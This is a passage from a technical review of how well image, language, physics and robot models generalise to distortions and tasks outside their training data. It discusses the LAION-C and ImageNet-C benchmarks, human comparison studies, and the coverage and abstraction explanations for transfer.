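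Models trained on web data can also do well on unfamiliar distortions and poorly on familiar ones. Luminance Checkerboard is one of the six supposedly novel distortions, yet a large vision transformer based on OpenAI's CLIP reached 98.6% on it. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3 onwards, even though noisy photographs are common online. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares CLIP models of the same size trained on different web collections. ImageNet-C's distortions at severity 3 fooled a model trained on 400 million pictures in 25.8% of cases, compared with 22.0% for a model trained on a larger, less strictly selected collection and 19.3% for one trained on two billion filtered pictures.

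**Distance from LAION.** The third piece of evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the averages $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the image features in two collections:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The first term measures the distance between the centres of the two collections, and the second measures how much their spreads differ. Using features from a CLIP-trained network, Li and colleagues found an FID of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

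FID is better evidence than difficulty that a distortion is absent from training data, because it compares the images directly with a web collection. But rare examples barely change FID, just as they barely change MMD, the distance between centres. If one in every thousand pictures in a two-billion-picture collection were a photo mosaic, there would be two million mosaics to learn from, yet the collection's average would move only a thousandth of the way towards them. A large FID therefore cannot establish that a distortion is absent. ImageNet-C, for example, has an FID of about 40 even though its corruptions are easy to find in LAION. Stronger distortions also tend to increase FID, whether or not they are new.

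The distance from each distorted image to its nearest LAION image would be more informative. Even that distance would be weak evidence about GPT-4o or Gemini, whose training sets are not public and may differ greatly from LAION.

Several of the six distortions resemble kinds of picture that people already make, such as photo mosaics and glitch art. The code for Glitched was inspired by a public program for making such pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues give collages as an example of the ambiguous images in their study of LAION, and collages have something in common with Stickers. Glitched and Geometric Shapes also resemble Glitch and Kaleidoscope, two of the attacks in ImageNet-UA. Li and colleagues acknowledge both precedents, but they report name searches only for ImageNet-C's corruptions. Searching for mosaics, collages and glitch art as well would have made the comparison fairer.

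LAION-C's distortions are probably rarer in web-scale training data than ImageNet-C's, especially in their exact form and at the highest intensity levels. The size of this difference is unknown and may vary between the six distortions.

The two benchmarks also rank models more similarly than their average scores suggest. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. If there are no ties, this means that both benchmarks put 83% of model pairs in the same order. This much agreement would be surprising if high scores on ImageNet-C came only from training on its corruptions, though Li and colleagues emphasise the disagreements. Part of the agreement is probably due to some models being better overall.

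### Fine-tuning on all six distortions

Low scores on LAION-C could mean that the distortions destroy too much of the picture. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a very large vision transformer, ViT-H, on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. ViT-H had first trained on two billion LAION pictures and then on ImageNet. The table also includes a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. The last column gives ViT-H's lead over the ResNet-50 before fine-tuning as a share of its lead after fine-tuning.

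| Distortion | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-H before (%) | ViT-H after (%) | Share of the final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 45.2 | 80.6 | 33% |
| Vertical Lines | 18.8 | 51.2 | 93.6 | 43% |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 | 64% |
| Geometric Shapes | 21.2 | 64.4 | 89.8 | 63% |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 24.6 | 67.4 | 29% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 23.4 | 88.2 | 97.8 | 87% |

The images still contain enough information for a network to recognise most of them. Accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0% on the strongest Vertical Lines and from 14.7% to 47.7% on the strongest Mosaic, while accuracy on undistorted images fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The published results for individual levels of Stickers and Geometric Shapes do not match the overall averages, so it is unclear at which levels accuracy on those two distortions improved.

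The network was fine-tuned on all six distortions, so its scores do not measure transfer between them. Measuring transfer would require fine-tuning on five distortions and testing on the sixth. Training on Mosaic might help with Stickers, or the reverse, because both insert pieces of other photographs. It is harder to guess whether either would help with Vertical Lines. The researchers designed the experiment only to show that LAION-C is solvable, and they ask others not to train on it except for analysis.

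The last column does not isolate the effect of web data, because the two networks also differ in size and design. Training on billions of web pictures did not guarantee a better score. A medium-sized transformer trained on a large version of ImageNet averaged 47.1% on LAION-C, while one trained on two billion LAION pictures averaged 36.4%, though it also processes images in coarser patches.

The training method may matter too. EVA-G, which had the highest average (67.5%), had learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, using a merged collection of 30 million images. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps with partly covered objects. If so, the training included something similar to Stickers and Geometric Shapes that no search of the images would reveal. The results for BEiT-v2, which also learns by filling in hidden parts, only partly fit this idea. Its large version beat the much larger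 ViT-H on Stickers, with 43.8% against 24.6%, but reached 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

### What the comparison with people shows

Li and colleagues showed LAION-C images to 19 university students to test whether people still outperform networks, as they mostly did in the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues. The students completed a total of 11,400 trials in a darkened room. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 categories. They received a bonus for high accuracy.

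| Distortion (accuracy in %) | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
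| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 |

The best models and the best people did about equally well on the first three distortions, and the models did far better on the other three. The best model varies from row to row. Comparing the best of each group also favours the models somewhat, because there were 58 of them and only about six people saw each distortion. The average person is a steadier reference, and the best model beat that average on all six distortions.

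These results show that the best vision models can recognise objects at least as well as people who see them briefly, even under strong artificial distortions that cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy to about 20%. This is a major change since 2018, whether or not the distortions were new to the models. But the results don't show that the models generalise to new distortions, because comparing them with people doesn't reveal what was in their training data.

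People and models also seem to solve the task differently. Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest level and 92% at the highest, and Geometric Shapes cover similar amounts. Li and colleagues think the models use whatever background remains visible, which would help them recognise a boat on water but could mislead them if the boat were in a car park.

They also compared mistakes, using a measure called *error consistency*:

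$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given their accuracies. If both are right half the time, $p_e$ is 50%. Matching outcomes on 65% of images would then give a $\kappa$ of 0.3, and perfect agreement would give 1. The measured values were no higher than about 0.45.

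Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that "out of distribution" has no clear meaning for people, who learn from a lifetime of varied experience and not from a fixed training set. They propose ranking distortions by how much they lower human accuracy:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_{ud}$ are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, converted to log-odds, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for undistorted images. Applying this to 65 combinations of distortion and strength from earlier experiments, they found that the pattern of people's mistakes depended much more on how difficult the images were than on the type of distortion. Models that combine vision and language made the most consistently human-like mistakes, but none agreed with people as closely as people agreed with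 one another.

The same scale could help to separate the effects of novelty and difficulty. Researchers could select images from ImageNet-C and LAION-C that people find equally hard and compare models' scores on them. A larger drop on LAION-C would be better evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar to the models than the current difference in average scores, although some distortions might still be harder for networks for other reasons.

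### Newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and no LAION-C scores appear to have been published for the leading models of 2026. In the closest work from that year, *Back to Source* (2026) uses the LAION-C distortions to evaluate test-time adaptation, and *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether models can name the type and severity of a distortion, not whether they can recognise an object despite it.

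Two other benchmarks test whether models can still answer questions about corrupted pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) finds that robustness does not simply increase with the number of parameters. *BRUCE* (2026), which uses science questions, similarly places InternVL2.5-8B among the most robust models, alongside the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 got none of the questions right in one multiple-choice chemistry set, even with clean images. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the questions, but guessing should get some of them right, so a fault in how the test was run or scored seems more likely. Either way, the result does not measure robustness to corruption.

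New LAION-C scores would also be harder to interpret than those from 2025, because the images and code are now public. Later web collections may contain them, and a model's developers may not know whether they are in its training set.

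## How the number and variety of training shifts affect transfer

When a model trained on a huge web collection of images copes with a distortion absent from that collection, the collection may have contained something similar enough to help, or the variety of its images may have led the model to learn a rule that works for distortions in general. Which explanation is right affects how well we should expect the model to handle the next new distortion.

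### Coverage and abstraction

If *coverage* is the explanation, each family of training shifts improves results only on similar test shifts, and a larger, more varied set helps because it is more likely to include something similar to a given test shift. If *abstraction* is the explanation, a sufficiently varied set makes a collection of special-case solutions harder to learn than a general solution, which also works on shifts outside the set.

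The coverage and abstraction explanations differ most in what they predict for a corruption family far from those in training. Under coverage, adding training families does not improve accuracy on the distant family until one of them is close to it. Under abstraction, accuracy should rise once the training set is varied enough, even if every training family is still far away, and distance should matter less after that. The 2018 networks that trained on eight conditions scored close to chance on a noise type left out of training, so they had clearly not learned a general rule, but eight conditions may be too few to learn one.

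Mintun and colleagues' results with subsets of AugMix transforms fit the coverage explanation well. They sorted the transforms so that the first 75 were the closest matches to the benchmark's 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. The roughly 100 transforms that slightly outperformed ordinary AugMix therefore included little more than one close match per combination. Mintun and colleagues did not then add augmentations for a second set of corruptions, so it is only an inference that doing so would reduce performance on the first set very little.

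The same experiment is also consistent with a more general benefit. Full AugMix lowers the error on CIFAR-10-C by about 16 points, though part of that may come from an extra loss term that this experiment left out. A network trained on the farthest transforms lost about 5 points, so it probably kept more than half of the benefit. It may have learned something general, or the farthest transforms may still have been fairly close, since they all combine the same few basic operations.

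Mintun and colleagues repeated their distance analysis on CIFAR-10-C-bar, whose corruptions they had chosen to be unlike those in CIFAR-10-C. For many of these corruptions, augmentation schemes whose nearest sample was closer to the corruption still tended to have lower error, though the relationship was weak for some, such as inverse sparkles. Good performance on the new benchmark can therefore also come from training augmentations that resemble the test corruptions.

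### How many families would cover the space?

If coverage is all there is, the number of families needed depends on how many independent ways a shift can vary. Imagine shifts as points in a space with $d$ dimensions that extends a distance $R$ in each direction, and suppose that training on one family gives good accuracy on everything within a distance $r$. The number of families needed to cover the space is then roughly

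$$N\approx\left(\frac{R}{r}\right)^{d}.$$

This example uses invented numbers, not estimates for real corruptions. Let $R=10$ and $r=2.5$, so four families are enough to cover each direction.

| Dimensions | Families needed | Share covered by 15 families | Fall in distance to the nearest family when their number doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4² = 16 | 94% | 29% |
| 10 | 4¹⁰ ≈ 1,050,000 | 0.0014% | 7% |

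Fifteen well-spaced families cover nearly all of a two-dimensional space of shifts but almost none of a ten-dimensional one. In ten dimensions, doubling their number to 30 would hardly bring a typical new shift any closer to the training set. The last column follows from the formula, because the distance within which $N$ families can cover a $d$-dimensional space shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$.

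Real shifts are unlikely to fill such a space evenly. Common ones may cluster in a small part of it, and one random augmentation scheme covers a region instead of a point. About 1,000 random AugMix transforms worked as well as millions on CIFAR-10-C, so the relevant space may be small enough to cover for corruptions like those. Nobody has measured $d$ or $r$ for image corruptions in general, so the formula is mainly useful for showing why success with a few families might not continue as the range of possible shifts grows.

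### Regression tasks far from the training set

The clearest evidence for abstraction comes from linear regression, a much simpler problem than image recognition. *In-context learning* lets a trained model pick up a new task from worked examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied it in small transformers that learned to do linear regression.

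A task is a list of ten hidden weights, $w$. The model receives up to 50 random inputs $x_i$ with their answers,

$$y_i=w^{\top}x_i+\epsilon_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is optional noise, and has to predict the answer for a further input. All the weight lists have length 1, so each task is a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. The angle between two tasks measures how different they are. At 90° their weights are uncorrelated, and at 180° every answer has the opposite sign.

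Goddard and colleagues drew the training tasks from a cap around one fixed direction. They trained twelve models, one for each cap half-angle from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each model on tasks at every angle from the cap's centre.

Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, the error was low and nearly the same at all test angles. At about 120°, the tasks opposite the cap's centre were still at least 55° from the nearest training task. A model that used the nearest training task in place of the true one would have had a squared error of at least $2-2\cos 55^\circ\approx 0.85$ on them, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The transformers did far better, so closeness to the training tasks cannot explain the result.

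Their errors resembled those of ordinary least squares, the standard formula for finding the weights from the examples. That formula works for any task on the sphere, but in this experiment, models trained on narrow caps were more accurate than least squares on their own tasks when they had only a few examples, because their training had already narrowed down roughly where the weights lay.

The transformers generalised to tasks outside the cap because training had not fitted them perfectly to the training distribution. An ideal statistician who knew that distribution would have ruled out those tasks, since they never occur in training, and chosen the closest task inside the cap.

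### Number and angle are different kinds of variety

Goddard and colleagues drew fresh tasks throughout training in their main experiment, but they also trained 480 models with between 4 and 2,048 distinct tasks, spread over caps of different sizes. Models trained on few tasks memorised them and failed on new ones, even within the cap. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks inside it but not outside. Models generalised to the whole sphere only if their training tasks were both numerous and widely spread. Counting training families would not reveal this difference, since 2,048 similar tasks can be less useful than fewer tasks spread over a wide angle.

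The angle comparison is also unusually well controlled. Every model trained for 58,000 steps with 128 sequences of examples per step, about 7.4 million sequences in all, and widening the cap changed neither the amount of data nor the number of tasks. Changing the number of tasks did change how often each one appeared, so the memorisation result reflects repetition as well as variety.

The threshold stayed near 120° when the researchers changed the number of dimensions or used transformers with two, three or ten layers. It was about 135° when they added noise to the answers or used a yes-or-no version of the task. For a small nonlinear function, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how they sampled the function's weights. The threshold therefore varies even among these simple problems.

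The phrase "far outside the training set" also needs some qualification. In three dimensions, a cap with a half-angle of 120° contains 75% of the sphere's surface. In ten dimensions it contains about 94%, because most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, and a 135° cap contains more than 99%. The unseen tasks were far from the training tasks, but they came from the small part of the sphere that training had left out. The threshold stayed the same as the share of the sphere covered in training changed, so that share alone doesn't determine when a model generalises.

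The result may not apply directly to corrupted images, for two further reasons. The regression tasks all follow one exact formula, while fog, pixelation and motion blur have no known formula in common. The transformer also receives up to 50 solved examples of each new task before it answers, whereas an image classifier usually receives no labelled foggy photographs before it has to classify one.

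### Combining known directions

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, provide a theory for a related case. They analyse a transformer reduced to a single simplified attention layer, which lets them calculate its best possible weights. The training tasks come from several separate groups, each confined to its own few directions in the space of task weights. The main experiments use 20 dimensions and two groups with five directions each. Each training task uses directions from only one group.

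The test tasks mix the groups. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ contain the directions of the two groups, the test directions are

$$U_{\text{test}}=U_1\cos\theta+U_2\sin\theta .$$

An angle of 0° or 90° gives one of the training groups, and any angle between them gives tasks that have zero probability in training. Kwon and colleagues proved that, with long enough sequences of examples, the error on these mixed tasks falls to the noise level, $\sigma^2$, at every angle, and that the same holds for more than two groups. The model can therefore handle any task in the *span* of the training tasks, which is the set of all combinations of the directions it has trained on.

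Outside the span, the theory predicts failure. If the test directions are tilted by an angle $\theta$ out of a span with $q$ dimensions, the error becomes

$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2 .$$

With $q=10$ and no noise, the predicted error is 2.5 for a tilt of 30° and 10 for a tilt of 90°, which is the same as always answering zero. Experiments with GPT-2, a standard transformer, matched both predictions. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern for nonlinear functions built from cosines or polynomials. A model trained separately on three basic functions could handle mixtures of them, but a model trained on only one could not.

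This kind of generalisation needs far fewer training families than coverage does. Ten groups with one direction each are enough to span a ten-dimensional space, compared with about a million families in the covering illustration. The smaller number is enough only if the tasks combine by simple addition, and image distortions may not. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, a network trained on pixel changes and on rotations did worse when the attacker could mix weaker versions of both.

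Kwon and colleagues suggest that in-context learning seems to generalise beyond its training distribution because the test tasks lie within the span of the training tasks. This cannot fully explain the results of Goddard and colleagues. The tasks in even a 15° cap span all ten dimensions, yet models trained on narrow caps failed outside them. The theory assumes very long sequences of examples and training tasks centred on zero, and neither assumption holds in that experiment. Being inside the span may be necessary in such problems, but it is evidently not sufficient, and the theory does not predict the 120° threshold.

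Goddard and colleagues also list published cases in which in-context regression failed. Transformers did badly on test tasks at right angles to all their training tasks, as one would expect from the formula for tilted directions. They largely failed when the rule connecting examples to answers changed, even after training on varied tasks. They also failed when the distribution of the inputs $x_i$ changed but the tasks did not. Goddard and colleagues suspect that the inputs in that last study were not varied enough, and their own test with more varied inputs showed a noisy improvement. Varied tasks therefore do not guarantee robustness to a change in the inputs, which is the kind of shift that image corruptions cause.

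### Variety, amount and repetition

Experiments with larger models have trouble isolating variety. If a training run uses $F$ families with $m$ different examples each, and the model sees every example $v$ times, the total amount of training is

$$B=F\times m\times v .$$

Raising $F$ must either raise $B$ or lower $m$ or $v$. If $B$ rises, a gain may come from the additional training. If $m$ or $v$ falls, the model gets less practice on each family or each example, which could hide a benefit of variety or produce one by preventing memorisation. More data may help little without the right variety. For instance, training CLIP on 57 million photographs instead of 4 million hardly narrowed its performance gap on drawings and paintings.

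### Language models that draw random samples

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained a language model to draw random outcomes with stated probabilities, varying the number of families while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Before this training, the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, described most of the distributions correctly but sampled from them badly. For a coin with a stated 0.005 probability of heads, it gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678.

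The training method samples 64 answers to the same prompt and compares each outcome's frequency with its target. An answer $x_i$ receives the reward

$$A_i=2\big(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big),$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the stated probability of that outcome and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is its frequency among the other 63 answers. Outcomes that come up too rarely earn a positive reward and become more likely.

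Arabi and colleagues tested the models on 100 distributions from five families that were absent from training. They measured the total variation distance between the sampled and stated distributions, which is 0.3 if a model asked for a fair coin gives heads 80% of the time. They then subtracted the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. The untrained model's median error was 0.589.

| Training set | Different distributions | Visits to each | Median error on unseen families | Reduction |
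|---|---|---|---|---|
| One geometric distribution | 1 | 2,400 | 0.397 | 33% |
| One family | 16 | 150 | 0.462 | 22% |
| Five families | 80 | 30 | 0.447 | 24% |
| Fifteen families | 240 | 10 | 0.394 | 33% |

Going from five families to fifteen reduced the error on a typical test distribution by 0.038 (95% interval 0.025 to 0.045). But a model trained on one distribution did about as well by this measure as one trained on 240. Results for the separate families explain most of this discrepancy.

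| Unseen family | Untrained | Trained on one distribution | Trained on five families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic series | 0.606 | 0.119 | 0.197 |
| Number of empty boxes | 0.615 | 0.456 | 0.547 |
| Highest of several dice | 0.662 | 0.701 | 0.522 |
| Hypergeometric | 0.654 | 0.693 | 0.545 |

The logarithmic series resembles the geometric distribution, because both start at 1 and give each larger number a lower probability. Training on a single geometric distribution greatly improved results on the logarithmic series but worsened them on dice and hypergeometric distributions. This model had not even learned to use the stated parameter. Its error reached 0.44 on a geometric distribution with a parameter far from the training value, while the error of the model trained on 16 geometric distributions stayed between 0.02 and 0.11 across a wide range of parameters.

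Training on five families lowered the error on all five unseen families, including triangular distributions, where it fell from 0.299 to 0.184. Variety so made transfer broader and safer, although the overall median barely reflected this. There was no sign of the sudden change seen in the regression experiment, and two thirds of the original error remained after training on fifteen families.

Arabi and colleagues point out that variety and repetition changed together, since the single distribution appeared 240 times as often as each of the 240 distributions did. Changing the wording of the prompts also made at least as much difference to the median error as tripling the number of families. All four training sets here used the same prompt format as the test. In the main experiment, which used a different format, training on five families lowered the median error to 0.376, slightly below the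 result for fifteen families in this comparison.

### Physics models trained on harder mixtures

A physics foundation model is a network meant to forecast many kinds of physical process, such as waves or turbulent flow, from a few initial frames. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of each of five model designs on eight physical equations.

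One study varied the complexity of the starting state and the amount of change between frames, which it controlled by skipping frames of a simulation. Training covered three combinations: simple states with small changes, medium states with medium changes, and complex states with large changes. Of three equally sized training mixtures, one favoured the simple combination, one weighted all three equally, and one favoured the complex combination.

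The table gives the average error relative to the size of the true values. The last two columns compare each model's error with its own error under the training conditions.

| Test conditions | Simple mixture | Balanced mixture | Complex mixture | Relative gap, simple | Relative gap, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.224 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New combinations | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.283 | 2.46 | 2.77 |
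| Amount of change outside the training range | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.424 | 4.33 | 4.98 |
| Starting state outside the range | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.288 | 2.40 | 2.66 |
| Both outside the range | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.416 | 4.36 | 4.96 |

The complex mixture gave lower average errors than the simple one in every row, but the relative gaps widened because errors fell proportionally more under familiar conditions than under new ones. Chu and colleagues conclude that harder training data did not consistently improve generalisation. The gaps look dramatic because the researchers averaged ratios over models and equations, which gives heavy weight to cases with a very small familiar error. When the amount of change is out of range, dividing the average errors instead gives a gap of 1.8 for the simple mixture and 1.9 for the complex one.

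The averages also don't show where performance got worse. Compared with the balanced mixture, the complex mixture lowered the error by 9.5% for complex states with large changes but raised it by 7.6% for simple states with small changes. Results improved most near the part of the training set that had grown, as expected if transfer depends on coverage.

All three mixtures contained the same three combinations, so this experiment tests the effect of their proportions, not of the number of conditions. The small effects fit the earlier finding that rare examples can be enough to learn from. A test of abstraction would need to add new combinations or equations while keeping the total amount of data the same.

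### Robots and the changes they resemble

Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, tested two augmentations, separately and together, on π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, two robot models that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. They trained both models further by trial and error in simulation.

In actor-critic training, one part of the network, the actor, chooses movements, and another, the critic, estimates how well the attempt is going. Grooten and Vanschoren altered only the images given to the critic. When they also altered the actor's images, training collapsed and the success rate under new conditions fell to about 0.1%.

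One augmentation, *overlay*, blends each camera image in equal parts with a random photograph. The other, *shift*, moves the image by up to 10 pixels. The test had 1,662 tasks with changed textures, lighting, object layout, camera position or image noise.

| Success rate (%) | π0.5: camera | π0.5: noise | π0.5: average of five changes | GR00T: camera | GR00T: noise | GR00T: average of five changes |
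|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 45.7 | 40.7 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 50.4 | 66.0 |
| Overlay | 55.1 | 67.8 | 81.7 | 34.0 | 59.3 | 66.0 |
| Shift | 57.7 | 54.4 | 78.9 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 76.0 |
| Both | 48.4 | 49.3 | 75.9 | 42.3 | 55.8 | 69.0 |

Grooten and Vanschoren observe that each augmentation helped most with the change it most resembled. Overlay alters the picture's appearance, and its largest gain on both models was on image noise. Shift alters the framing, and its largest gain on GR00T was on camera position. The exception was shift on π0.5, which raised the success rate by 13.7 points on noise and 12.0 on camera position. The pattern is more consistent when the two augmentations are compared with each other. On both models, shift helped more with camera position and overlay helped more with noise, although the difference on GR00T's noise tasks was only 0.9 points.

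Using both changes did worse than using the better one alone, by 5.8 points on π0.5 and 7.0 on GR00T. The researchers applied both changes to the same picture, which made the distortion stronger as well as more varied. If the combined training set had only included more kinds of picture, coverage would predict that using both would do better. Strength also matters on its own, as average success for π0.5 rose from 77.0% when the random photograph made up a tenth of the blend to 81.7% at a half, then fell to 76.6% at nine tenths.

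Choosing one augmentation at random for each picture would have tested variety better, because some pictures would then have closely resembled each type of change. Each configuration was also trained only once. Re-evaluating the same trained model changed its average by 0.06 points for π0.5 and 1.77 for GR00T, but the variation between training runs could be larger.

More variety did help in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025). The researchers trained the visual part of a robot policy on recorded demonstrations of the tasks and still pictures of many scenes. Its features had to be similar for pictures of the same scene with a different camera position, lighting or clutter, and different for pictures of different scenes. The table gives success rates with new camera positions. The number of pictures is the product of the first two columns.

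| Scenes | Altered versions per scene | Pictures | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 | 48 |

These camera positions were new, but the training set already contained many examples of the same type of change. Denser coverage of a known type would produce this steady rise, so the rise doesn't show transfer to an unseen type.

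Every increase in variety also added pictures, but a rough comparison is still possible. Each doubling of the versions per scene added 5 points, while increasing the number of scenes a hundredfold added 16 points, or about 2.4 per doubling. For the same proportional increase in pictures, showing each scene in more ways seems to have helped about twice as much as adding scenes. Yang and colleagues could test this by comparing 10,000 scenes in ten versions each with 5,000 scenes in twenty, which would keep the total at 100,000 pictures.
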